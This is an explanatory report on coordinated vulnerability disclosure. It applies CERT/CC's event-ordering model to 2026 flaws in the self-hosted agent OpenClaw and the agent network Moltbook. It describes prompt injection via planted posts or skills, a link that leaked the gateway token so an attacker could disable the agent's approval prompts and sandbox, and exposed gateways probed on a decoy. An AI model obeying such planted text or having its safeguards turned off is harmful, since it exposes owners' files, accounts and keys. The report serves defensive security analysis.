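# Vulnerability disclosure for fast-spreading, hobbyist-built AI agents

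## What is vulnerability disclosure, and what is the waiting period for?

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or its configuration that lets someone do things they shouldn't be able to do, such as read another person's files or run commands on their computer. Vulnerability disclosure is the process of telling others about a flaw, including whom the finder tells, how much, and when. The usual custom is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline. A maintainer is a person, paid or not, who decides what goes into a project's code and releases. *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (Householder and Spring, 2022) calls coordinated disclosure the consensus response to the persistence of vulnerable software. The long-standing alternative is full disclosure, which means publishing everything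 immediately, whether or not a fix exists.

The disclosure window is the time between the private report and the publication of details, and it often lasts up to 90 days. This arrangement suits a company with paid security staff and a way to send updates to its customers. In 2026, researchers began applying it to AI agents written by one person or a few volunteers and installed by many thousands of people within weeks. Whether the wait still protects anyone in these cases depends on its purpose, which is easiest to see by following a single flaw.

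### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher is reading the code of a free photo-album program, which thousands of people run at home, and notices that any visitor to an album can read every file on the owner's disk. The flaw may be years old, but as far as anyone knows, only the researcher is aware of it. To confirm that it is real, the researcher writes an exploit, a working method of using the flaw, and tries it on a test machine.

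Next, the researcher reports the flaw privately, using the security address on the project's website. If there is no address, or nobody answers, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports on to the people responsible. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, consulted 49 experts, and found that researchers often did not know what to report or where.

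The maintainer then triages the report, which means reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is real and judging how much it matters. If the flaw is real, the maintainer writes a fix (a patch) and tests it. Testing matters because fixes can be incomplete. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Until the fix is out, everyone who knows about the flaw is usually under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until a set date.

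On that date the maintainer releases a new version and publishes an advisory, a notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The flaw also gets a CVE record, an entry with a unique number in the shared public catalogue of vulnerabilities. News reports tend not to distinguish these steps. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) treats the notice to the maintainer, the advisory, the reservation of a CVE number and the publication of the CVE record as four separate events, since any of them can happen without the next.

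None of this protects anyone's photo albums until they install the new version. Even that may not be enough, because a program that was already running can keep using the old code in memory until someone restarts it. Owners need the announcement in order to act, but there is no way to tell them without also telling people who want to read other people's files. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research in which both disclosure and the release of a patch made attacks more frequent in the short run.

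### Which orders of events are possible, and which are good

Householder and Spring reduce the story to six events, each with a letter. CERT/CC gives the definitions in CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*:

- V: the vendor, meaning whoever maintains the software, becomes aware of the flaw.
- F: a fix is ready.
- D: the fix is deployed, that is, in place on the systems that need it.
- P: the public becomes aware of the flaw.
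- X: an exploit is public, in enough detail for others to repeat it.
- A: someone has observed attacks that use the flaw.

Older models merged the last two, public exploits and observed attacks. The new one separates them because criminals can attack with a method they never publish, and many published exploits never turn up in an attack.

Six events can fall in 6! = 720 orders, but most are impossible. A maintainer must know of a flaw (V) before a fix can be ready (F), and the fix must be ready before anyone can install it (D), which leaves a sixth of the orders, or 120. The model adds two simplifications. If the public learns of a flaw before the maintainer does, the maintainer learns of it immediately afterwards. If an exploit appears before the public knows of the flaw, the public learns of it immediately afterwards. These rules leave 70 orders, and CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and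 Possible Histories in CVD* lists them all.

To compare the 70 histories, CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* names twelve preferences about the order of pairs of events. Nine put each event on the maintainer's side (V, F and D) before each of P, X and A. Two more have the public learn of a flaw before an exploit is public and before attacks start. The last puts a public exploit before attacks. CERT/CC explains that this last preference reflects the advantage attackers have when they hold a method nobody else has seen, and that it does not endorse publishing exploits.

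The best order, V F D P X A, satisfies all twelve preferences. The worst, A X P V F D, satisfies none. In that order, attacks begin first, then the attackers' method becomes public, and the maintainer learns of the flaw at the same time as everyone else.

The best order isn't possible for much software, though. If a company runs a program on its own servers, it can install the fix everywhere before telling the public. If users run the program themselves, they normally have to hear about the fix before they can install it, so P comes before D. The best realistic order for the photo album is V F P D X A, which meets eleven of the twelve preferences. A fix to Apache James, a free mail server, came close to this order in 2017. According to the timeline in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the repaired version reached a public store of software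 packages on 19 October, the project announced the security release late the same evening, and the version appeared on the code-hosting site GitHub about seven hours later. After that, the outcome depended on how fast people upgraded.

An example of a bad order comes from October 2026, when the PHP Foundation released fixes for two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. Syed and Khan recount that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported exploitation attempts from before the public disclosure. That puts A ahead of P, and ahead of D for every site owner who was waiting for an announcement. However long the gap was, secrecy during it kept the owners uninformed and did nothing to hinder the people making the attempts. AWS was unsure whether the attempts worked on real systems, so under a strict reading of the definitions they might not count as A.

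CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often a good order would occur by luck, supposing that at each stage every event that could come next is equally likely. At the outset, V, P or X can settle whether the maintainer learns before the public does, since X also informs the public. V therefore comes before P one time in three. Once the maintainer knows, F must come before both P and X, which again has a one in three chance, so a fix exists before publicity one time in nine. D must then also come before P and X, so the fix is in place everywhere before publicity one time in 27, or 3.7%.

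Of the 312 vulnerabilities in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*, 268 (86%) had a fix before disclosure, compared with the 11% expected by chance. This is decent evidence that people who coordinate get the fix out first. It is weaker evidence that the custom keeps users safe, because the comparison is with random events rather than with a world in which researchers publish immediately and maintainers rush to fix the problem. The figures also don't show whether users installed the fixes.

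The model has the same gap, as CERT/CC partly acknowledges. In the order V F P X A D, the fix is ready before the flaw becomes public, then an exploit appears, then attacks begin, and users install the fix last. That order still meets nine of the twelve preferences, although attackers may have reached every user by then. CERT/CC notes that the interval between events can matter more than their order, and lists among the model's limits that "fix deployed" is really a gradual spread, in which each installed copy has its own state. A single D is adequate for software with one operator, but for software with a hundred thousand it doesn't show how many have installed the fix.

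### How long people wait, and on what conditions

CERT/CC announced in October 2000 that it would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report (CERT/CC, 2000), and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps that period. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has long been associated with a 90-day wait. It changed its rules on 13 November 2026, and *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out the new ones. The Zero Day Initiative, a scheme run by the security company TrendAI that buys flaws from their finders, gives its terms in its *Disclosure Policy*. Two private mailing lists for distributions, the groups that package Linux and similar free operating systems for users, have the shortest waits. Their rules are in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*.

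| Body | Normal wait | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the initial report, fix or no fix | Usually shorter for flaws under attack or especially serious ones; longer where a standard or a core part of an operating system has to change |
| Project Zero | 90 days from the report, fix or no fix; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days for flaws under attack; earlier if the vendor asks, or if others have already published the details |
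| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days, if the vendor answers | As little as 15 business days from first contact if the vendor stays silent; 30, 60 or 90 days when an earlier patch was faulty |
| Openwall's lists | 14 days at most, preferably under 7 | A fix in a public code repository normally ends the secrecy at once |

These numbers don't measure quite the same thing. CERT/CC tells vendors that it counts from its first attempt to contact them, so the period runs even if they never read the message. The Zero Day Initiative tries twice, five business days apart, and if the vendor doesn't respond, it may go through an intermediary before publishing. Some users may also be less exposed than others during its 120 days, because TrendAI may send its own customers protective filters on the day it notifies the vendor. For faulty patches, the Zero Day Initiative gives 30 days if the flaw is critical and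 attacks are under way or imminent, 60 if the flaw is critical or high in severity but the first patch gives some protection and attacks are not imminent, and 90 otherwise.

The Linux lists can be so strict because they cover only the last stage of disclosure. Openwall advises reporters to contact the software's developers first so that a fix is ready. For flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the system), it requires reporters to wait for the fix before they notify the lists. The distributions then need a few days to package it. The reporter may withhold an exploit for up to 30 days after the main announcement.

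*90+30 policy* describes the two-part waiting period that Project Zero used until November. A vendor had 90 days from the report to produce a patch. If it met the deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so the details of a bug patched on day 47 came out on day 77. The 90 days were meant to put F before P, and the extra 30 to put D before attacks by anyone who needed the details. The new rule drops the extra 30 days, and Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report whatever the vendor has done.

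A deadline is also meant to put pressure on the vendor. CERT/CC argues that without a responsible channel, finders feel they must publish to force a repair. Project Zero (2019) observed one vendor responding 40% faster over seven years of reports on the same product, and another issuing security updates twice as often. Both vendors are commercial, and Project Zero picked the examples itself, but they fit the common experience that deadlines help people finish things.

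Deadlines can only push vendors so far, so Project Zero is moving to 30 days in steps. The vendors it consulted worried that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, that their staff would put Project Zero's reports ahead of worse flaws reported by others, and that vendors who could not possibly meet the deadline would stop trying.

### What a window takes for granted

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only from people who don't know about it, so a disclosure window relies on discovery being rare, as Lbath and colleagues point out. They quote an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year. At a steady rate, that makes about a 1.4% chance that someone else will find a flaw during a 90-day window, which is a small risk to accept for a tested fix. If the yearly figure were 50%, the chance would be about 16%, and waiting would be much harder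 to justify. Some people have already stopped assuming that discovery is rare. AI laboratories have begun to shorten their own windows, and Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that the Linux kernel's developers now handle bugs found with AI in public because several people keep finding the same ones.

A window also depends on exploits taking time to build. Somebody who reads an advisory, or compares the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, still has to turn that knowledge into a working attack, and users can install the fix in the meantime. Silvanovich argues that language models have shortened this work so much that vendors should plan as if attacks began on the day of the patch. That was the reason for scrapping the extra 30 days. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found that the time from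 disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably so far. The two positions are compatible because the records average over many flaws that nobody is in a hurry to attack, and a vendor still has to prepare for a flaw that somebody wants to exploit quickly.

The maintainer must also be able to use the waiting period. CERT/CC defends its 45 days by saying that this is already a tough deadline for a large organisation. None of the four bodies in the table sets a separate period for small ones, though CERT/CC will negotiate. A volunteer who answers security mail after work may need longer than a company, or may fix the flaw the same evening because there is no committee to ask. The number of reports matters as much as the difficulty of fixing each flaw. *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) describes projects overwhelmed by reports, and welcomes the decision of curl, a widely used tool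 for transferring data, to take reports of low and medium severity in public like any other bug. Keeping a flaw secret is extra work, which may not be worthwhile for a minor one.

The remaining assumption is that users will install the fix. If most don't, even a perfectly run embargo ends with a public description of a flaw they still have. Lbath and colleagues cite research on businesses where a patch for ordinary client software could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Those businesses had staff to install patches, while a hobbyist running software at home may not know that an advisory exists.

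### What a self-hosted AI agent is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages. It is self-hosted when the user runs it on a personal computer or a rented server, instead of using it as a service on a company's machines. OpenClaw, which spread very quickly in early 2026, is the best-known example. The user types a request, often in an ordinary chat app, and the program passes it to a language model, which may run on a company's machines elsewhere. The model replies with an action, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the job is done. To be of much use, such an agent needs access to the user's files, to mail, calendar and chat accounts, and to keys, the secret strings of characters that let a program use a paid service in the user's name. Many agents also have access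 to a shell, the command line that can start almost any program on the machine. The flaw in the photo album exposed the files on one disk, but a comparable flaw in an agent can expose everything the user has connected to it and let an outsider send mail, spend money and delete files as the user.

The best-known agents of this kind are open source, which means that the author publishes the code under a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and share it. This is a large part of why they spread so fast and why strangers contribute improvements and bug reports. It also means that everyone can usually see a fix as soon as the maintainer adds it to the public repository, which may be hours or days before there is a release to install. Openwall would already count such a flaw as public. Some people run altered copies, which don't get the fix until somebody adds it to them. The maintainer generally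 has no list of who runs the program and cannot update an instance, or running copy, unless its owner has arranged for updates, so an agent that someone installed and forgot about keeps the flaws it had when it was installed.

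## What happened when flaws were found in OpenClaw and Moltbook?

### A weekend project under several names

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a small tool for WhatsApp. Its author, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, calls it a weekend project in the OpenClaw blog post that introduced its current name. Willison (2026) found in the revision history of the project's front page that it was called Warelay and CLAWDIS before it was Clawdbot, which many accounts give as its first name. On 27 January 2026 Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot because Anthropic's lawyers had objected to a name that played on the company's model Claude. A few days later it became OpenClaw. The first serious flaw reports arrived that same week, so people wrote about the program under three names.

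By the end of January, OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, which are bookmarks that users give to projects they like. By mid-February, Willison counted 196,000 stars and 10,000 changes to the code from 600 contributors. Stars don't measure installations, and nobody has a reliable count of users. The University of Hong Kong's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* (2026) estimated from download figures that there were 300,000 to 400,000 users in early February. That is probably too high, since anyone who installs two versions in a week adds two downloads.

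Steinberger wrote in the same post that the project had "grown far beyond what I could maintain alone". In the preceding days he had been adding maintainers, setting up ways to handle the large number of bug reports and proposed changes, and trying to work out how to pay people. In mid-February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

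The post also calls security the top priority and counts 34 security-related changes in the new release. It warns that prompt injection remains unsolved across the industry. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. Steinberger advised users to choose strong models and study the project's security guidance. He described the project as "open to everyone" and named no required level of skill. After a great many people had already installed the program, a maintainer known as Shadow warned more bluntly on Discord that it was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

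### Gateways that let strangers in

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a program that keeps running in the background, receives messages from the owner's chat apps and passes commands to the agent. Steinberger designed it for use on the owner's machine. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) traces two early weaknesses in the gateway through the project's code.

The simpler flaw was that the gateway required no authentication by default. Unless the owner had set a password or a token (a secret string used like a password), anyone who could connect had full access. This is tolerable when only programs on the same computer can connect, but many owners had put their gateways on public servers.

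The other weakness affected some of the more careful owners, who had put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway. A reverse proxy is a program that receives connections from the internet and passes them on, and using one is common and usually sensible. But the gateway trusted any connection from its own machine, including those passed on by a proxy running there. As a result, the gateway treated every visitor from the internet as the owner unless the owner had configured it to recognize the proxy.

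Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, reported the proxy problem to the developers and described exposed gateways in a public post. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes O'Reilly as saying that an intruder with access to such a gateway could obtain every credential the agent used, read months of private messages from every connected app, and filter or alter what the owner saw. A quick search had turned up hundreds of exposed servers.

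404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes this as the first of three demonstrations. The other two involved the project's public store of skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. O'Reilly planted a harmless skill there and inflated its download count. He told 404 Media that Steinberger took the reports seriously, had "no ego about it" and immediately began releasing fixes. O'Reilly wrote some of the fixes himself.

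On 26 January, the developers changed the gateway's code so that it no longer treated proxied connections as local unless the owner had listed the proxy as trusted. The gateway also began to require a password or token, and a further change the same day removed the option of running without one.

The fixes did not yet help most owners. OpenClaw (2026) lists a stable release on 25 January, before the fixes, and the next one, version 2026.1.29, on 30 January at 05:24 UTC. For more than three days, anyone who read the code could see the fixes, but people who installed only stable versions could not get them. Fogel and Cohen's article of 29 January told readers to update to the latest release, but for most of that day the latest stable release still had both weaknesses.

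### What arrived at a decoy

Fogel and Cohen work for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. To see who was looking for Clawdbot gateways, they put a server online that imitated one on the usual port, and recorded what strangers sent to it. The first probes came within minutes.

Some visitors tried prompt injection, while others bypassed the language model and sent requests directly to the gateway. In one recorded session, the visitor checked that the target was genuine, listed its agents and conversations, and asked for the configuration file, where a real gateway keeps its keys in plain text. Other visitors asked the decoy to use an older version of the gateway's protocol. Fogel and Cohen interpreted this as an attempt to exploit weaknesses that the developers had fixed in newer releases.

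They also suggest that these requests mean attackers were finding unpatched machines. A decoy can't establish that, because it records only what people try against it, and someone running an automatic scan may keep trying the old protocol whether or not it ever works.

Fogel and Cohen also argue that the attackers had read the source code, because every method probed exists in it. But their own list includes commands that the gateway has never supported, which they trace to a flaw in a different tool, built for Google's Gemini models. Somebody had apparently taken a general scanning kit and added the places where Clawdbot stores its files. This is less sophisticated than reading the source, but it shows that Clawdbot had become worth adding to the kit within about two months of its first line of code.

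The dataset is small. All the traffic came from seven internet addresses, with 67% from just one. Fogel and Cohen give percentages without a total or a running time, and a hundred requests could have produced their figures. Some of the visitors may have been researchers, since O'Reilly and others were examining the same software that week. The study is good evidence that strangers were trying to get into exposed gateways by 29 January, but it doesn't show how many attackers there were or whether any of them got into a real gateway.

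### CVE-2026-25253: a link that gave away the token

An owner could avoid both weaknesses by keeping the gateway off the internet, but that did not protect against the flaw later assigned CVE-2026-25253.

The owner manages OpenClaw through a control page in a web browser, which stores the gateway's token. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a link could specify which gateway the control page connected to. The page then connected without asking the owner and sent that gateway the token. An attacker could collect the token on their own server by getting the owner to click such a link or visit a page that opened one.

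An attacker with a stolen token could get into a gateway that accepted connections only from the owner's computer by going through the owner's browser, which runs on that computer. Browsers generally stop one website from interacting freely with another, but for the kind of connection OpenClaw used, they leave it to the receiving program to check which site the connection comes from. The gateway didn't check. A malicious page open in the owner's browser could therefore connect to the gateway, present the stolen token and issue commands as the owner.

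Those orders could include switching off the safety features. OpenClaw normally asked before running dangerous commands, and owners could confine commands to a sandbox, a walled-off environment on the machine. The token carried permission to change both settings. Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst, who was one of the people who found the flaw, told The Hacker News (2026) that the developers had built these defences to contain a misbehaving model. They did not stop this attack, though users might have expected them to.

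Two companies found the flaw independently, both with automated tools. According to Branquinho's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (2026), Ethiack's AI testing program took an hour and 44 minutes to go from first examining a running copy to confirming the flaw. (RCE, or remote code execution, means that an outsider can run commands on someone else's machine.) At depthfirst, a code scanner flagged the leaking token, and Levin combined it with the missing check on connections, which he had found himself. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) acknowledges that someone else had reported the same bug.

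| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January, 13:21 | Ethiack's program starts testing |
| 26 January, 18:02 | Ethiack reports the flaw to the maintainers |
| 27 January, 17:12 | Ethiack submits a proposed fix, at the maintainers' request |
| 28 January, 21:32 | The fix enters the main version of the code |
| 29 January, 16:38 | A post on X demonstrates the flaw |
| 29 January | Ethiack publishes its write-up, with a link to a working exploit |
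| 30 January, 05:24 | The project releases stable version 2026.1.29, with the fix |
| 1 February | depthfirst publishes its write-up, with a link to the project's advisory |
| 1 February, 22:34 | The CVE record appears |
| 2 February, 23:41 | GitHub adds the advisory to its reviewed database |
| 3 February, 14:36 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA records its assessment |

The time of the X post comes from its identification number, which encodes when it was posted. GCVE (2026), a database that collects official vulnerability records, lists the post with the tag "Exploit". If the tag is right, a demonstration was public almost 13 hours before the stable release. Branquinho's write-up told readers to update immediately, but the fix it pointed to was a code change that most owners would not have known how to install. Some people could have got the fix earlier through a test version, since Snyk's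 *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package, versions &lt;2026.1.29-beta.1* (2026) lists a beta as the first fixed version. It credits both Levin and Ethiack's André Baptista with the discovery.

The maintainers acted quickly. They put the fix in the main code about 51 hours after the report and in a stable release three and a half days after it, while the project was changing its name. The official CVE record took longer. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows that the number was reserved and the record published within the same second, more than two and a half days after the release. Owners who relied on CVE records would have learned about the flaw after the write-ups came out, including one with a working exploit.

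### Did anyone use it against real victims?

Many web pages say the OpenClaw flaw was exploited. ClawSpiral's *Critical OpenClaw Vulnerability CVE-2026-25253 Actively Exploited* (2026) even says the OpenClaw team confirmed it. But the page gives the severity as 9.8 out of 10, where the official record has 8.8, and lists everything before "v3.x" as affected, although the project numbers its versions by date. It also describes an attack through an exposed port, when the main danger of the flaw was that it didn't need one. Because the page gets so many checkable details wrong, it gives no reason to believe its claim of exploitation, which can't be checked.

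The official records contain no such confirmation. On 3 February, CISA classed the known exploitation as "proof of concept", on a scale that runs from "none" to "active". Snyk's entry has the same label. CISA also judged that a successful attack would give total control, but that attackers could not automate the attack from start to finish, which makes sense because each victim has to open a page.

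GCVE's October 2026 copy of the record has the same CISA assessment, dated 3 February, but CISA may not have revisited it, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The copy also includes a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will observe exploitation of a flaw in the next 30 days. This flaw scored about 24%, higher than almost 98% of others, while Snyk's page shows 0.09%. The higher figure may have led to some of the confident headlines, but it is a forecast and doesn't record any attack.

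Nobody has produced a confirmed case of an attack, but some may have gone unnoticed because they would have been hard to detect. Levin's version took milliseconds and needed no further action from the victim once the page was open, and a hobbyist at home has no security staff to check the logs.

A related flaw, which another security company, Oasis Security, named ClawJacked, surfaced in February. Admin By Request, a software vendor, reports that the project fixed it in version 2026.2.25 on 26 February, within 24 hours of the private report. The vendor also says that ClawJacked shares the number CVE-2026-25253, which can't be right because the official record covers only versions before 2026.1.29. The vendor puts the January fix at under 24 hours too, against about 51 in Ethiack's timeline, so its figure for ClawJacked needs some caution. If that figure is roughly correct, the project had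 become faster over the month, and had published a release in that time as well as changing the code.

### Moltbook: repaired in an evening

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents, many of them copies of OpenClaw, post and comment while people look on. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 and said publicly that he had written none of its code, which an AI wrote from his description. Unlike OpenClaw, Moltbook is a single website with one operator, so there was only one copy to repair.

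Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database hosting service. A site built on Supabase sends each visitor's browser a key, which is safe to make public as long as the site's owner has also set rules about which rows of data each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that the company's researchers found the key within minutes of browsing the site as ordinary visitors, and that it gave them access to the entire database.

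Moltbook's database exposed 1.5 million tokens for agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages from some 4,000 conversations. A few messages contained working keys for other companies' services, because users had assumed no one else could read them. The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents. Anyone could also edit any post, which was more worrying than the leak because thousands of agents were reading those posts. An outsider could have planted a prompt injection in a popular post, where agents with access to their owners' files would read it.

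Wiz contacted Schlicht through a private message on X at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and reported the exposed accounts table at 22:06. Moltbook's first fix, at 23:29, closed the tables with accounts and owners. A second, at 00:13, closed the private messages table and several others. At 00:31 Wiz found that it could still alter posts, and Moltbook blocked this at 00:44. At 00:50 Wiz found more open tables, one of which held the addresses of 29,631 people who had signed up for a future product. Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00.

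The whole repair took just under three hours, which is very fast, but it needed four attempts, and Wiz had to check again after each one. If its researchers had stopped after one report, Moltbook would have fixed the problem they described and left another vulnerability open.

O'Reilly had found the same fault independently but had a different experience reporting it. BeyondMachines' *Researcher reports that AI social network Moltbook leaks all AI agent authentication* says that he spent several hours trying to contact the founders before he reached Schlicht on X and sent repair instructions. In 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, O'Reilly recalls that when he offered to help, Schlicht replied, "I'm just going to give everything to AI." Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that 404 Media confirmed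 the fault by changing O'Reilly's Moltbook account with his permission.

O'Reilly also made the exposure public on 31 January. The AI Times' *Moltbook Database Exposed* (2026) quotes a post on X in which he wrote that Moltbook was exposing its whole database, and reports that he posted it after going hours without a reply. The AI Times is not a strong source. If its sequence is right, O'Reilly announced the fault while the database was still open, and anyone who saw the post needed only a browser to exploit it.

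### 470 advisories in 75 days

By February, many people were looking for flaws in OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, by Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University, covers all 470 security advisories on the project between 31 January and 15 April and divides them into three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of the month, a peak of more than twelve a day, while developers were still merging fixes from the first wave. The remaining 247 came between March and mid-April. At the late-February peak, the project had only just begun to recruit maintainers, and Suwansathit and colleagues observe that it drew this attention when it had no mature process for handling disclosures.

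Most of the flaws were of familiar kinds. The gateway accounts for 121 of them, including seven critical and 47 high in severity, and the connections to chat apps account for 119. Only 11 concern the text that the language model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. O'Reilly similarly told 404 Media that every flaw he had found was of a type that had affected ordinary software for decades. The low count for prompt injection may also reflect what researchers file as advisories, since it lacks the kind of clear fix that a missing password check has.

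The total of 470 overstates the number of separate mistakes. OpenClaw supported 15 messaging platforms, each with its own code for deciding whose messages to accept. Many of the flaws in that code came from the same error of identifying people by details they could change, such as a display name. The part of the program that decides which commands may run accounted for 77 advisories, and many of these came from the same mistaken assumption that a program can tell what a command will do from its text.

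The list also understates the danger because attackers can combine flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues showed that the flaws in three advisories, each rated moderate or high, together let an outsider with no password run commands on the owner's machine. Levin's attack in January had also combined two bugs. A maintainer who triages twelve reports a day by severity will put the moderate ones aside, and a finder may see little harm in publishing one. Either decision could leave attackers with the flaw they need to complete a longer attack.

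### Attacked, or only open to attack

Most of this history is about what attackers could have done. Strangers attacked Fogel and Cohen's decoy, but it had no owner to harm. O'Reilly reached credentials on real gateways, and PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* classes the case as an exercise. There are demonstrations of attacks using CVE-2026-25253. The only people known to have used Moltbook's open database are researchers and journalists. Wiz reports no sign of anyone else, though it could hardly have ruled out other access from outside. The advisories mostly describe weaknesses, but at least one describes a malicious skill that carried a program for installing malware.

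The six-event model from the previous section helps show where the timing went wrong. O'Reilly reported the open gateways to the maintainers (V) and posted about them publicly (P). Branquinho mentions that post as part of the discussion that prompted Ethiack's test, so it was out by 26 January, the day of the fixes (F). There was hardly a separate public exploit (X), because connecting to an open gateway was the exploit. If we count attempts on a decoy as attacks (A), these had begun by 29 January, before a stable version existed and so before most owners could deploy the fix (D). The order V P X F A D satisfies seven of CERT/CC's twelve preferences, but the attempts may have started before the fixes, which would lower the count.

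The result for CVE-2026-25253 depends on what counts as a fix being ready. If the repaired code of 28 January counts, the order is V F P X D, with any attacks still to come, and it satisfies ten preferences. For an owner who installs only stable releases, the fix became ready on 30 January, after the exploit was public, so the order is V P X F D and satisfies eight. CERT/CC's definitions allow both readings, which give different results here because the repaired code was public more than a day before the stable release.

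ClawJacked seems to have been fixed before it was publicized, though this rests on one vendor's account, which is weak evidence. For the 470 advisories, nobody has worked out case by case which came first. An advisory gives the date a flaw was made public, and usually the date a fix was released, but not the date the last owner installed it.

Wiz published its Moltbook findings only after every repair was in place, which fits the best order, V F D P (the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is deployed, the public learns of the flaw). If O'Reilly posted publicly while the database was still open, P came before F and D, and the disclosure did not meet two or three of the twelve preferences. The exposure after his post was still short because Schlicht ran the only copy of Moltbook.

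## How soon after disclosure do attacks begin?

Security companies usually answer this question with a single figure, the time-to-exploit. It is the number of days from a reference date to the first known attack on a flaw, and it is negative if the attack came before that date. Recent reports give figures from −7 to 80 days. The figures differ mostly because the reports count from different dates, cover different flaws and use different kinds of average.

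### Where the clock starts and stops

Some studies measure time-to-exploit from the day the maintainer released a patch, and others from the day the CVE record appeared. The choice makes no difference if a large company publishes both on the same morning, but it can change the result substantially for a small project. OpenClaw's repaired code for CVE-2026-25253 was public four days before the CVE record, and the stable release came in between. If someone had attacked an owner at noon on 31 January, the time-to-exploit would have been 2.6 days from the repaired code, 1.3 days from the release, and minus 1.4 days from the CVE record.

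The last result would make the flaw look like a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists, even though the owner could have installed the fix a day earlier. Studies that count from the CVE record assume that defenders learn of a flaw when its record appears. That assumption is less reliable for projects that are slow to request a record.

The end of the interval is uncertain too. The first known attack is only the first that somebody noticed and reported, so the true delay is often shorter than the published one. If an investigator later finds an older attack in a victim's logs, the end date becomes earlier. Some studies use an even later end date, the day a government agency listed the flaw as exploited.

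### Three studies, three answers

The most quoted figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which measures the mean time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. Lbath and colleagues report that this mean fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. Kutscher (2026) concludes in *M-Trends 2026* that exploitation now routinely begins before a patch is out.

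A negative mean doesn't establish that. Suppose attackers exploit eight of ten flaws 3 days after the patch and the other two 47 days before it. The mean is (8 × 3 − 2 × 47) / 10 = −7 days, but the median is +3 days. Anyone who installed each patch within two days would have done so before attacks began on eight of the ten flaws.

Very long secret campaigns pull the mean down even more. Lbath and colleagues cite older research in which zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. One flaw with that lead, averaged with 30 flaws that attackers exploited 3 days after the patch, also gives a mean of about minus 7 days. Mandiant's figure could therefore mean that attackers struck before the patch for most flaws, for one in five or for one in 31. A median would help distinguish these cases.

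Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) bases its figures on the company's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Neither the report nor Kutscher's summary gives the number of flaws used to calculate the mean. Kutscher presents the minus 7 while discussing espionage groups that break into routers and other network equipment, and such groups have good reason to look for flaws unknown to others. The figure may well be right for the organisations that hire Mandiant, but someone running an agent at home probably has different attackers.

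Lbath and colleagues counted the days from each flaw's CVE record to its listing in CISA's known-exploited list, a catalogue of vulnerabilities for which the US agency has reliable evidence of attacks. They kept only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the record. They also required at least 104 days of follow-up for every record, because otherwise the latest months would look fast when their slower attacks simply hadn't happened yet. The median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record, with no trend in either measure.

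VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, keeps a longer list of them than CISA does. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analysed the 495 flaws, old and new, for which the first evidence of exploitation emerged in the first half of 2026. The median time from CVE record to evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23.43% of the flaws, that evidence appeared on or before the day of publication, compared with 28.93% in 2025.

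| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws included | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
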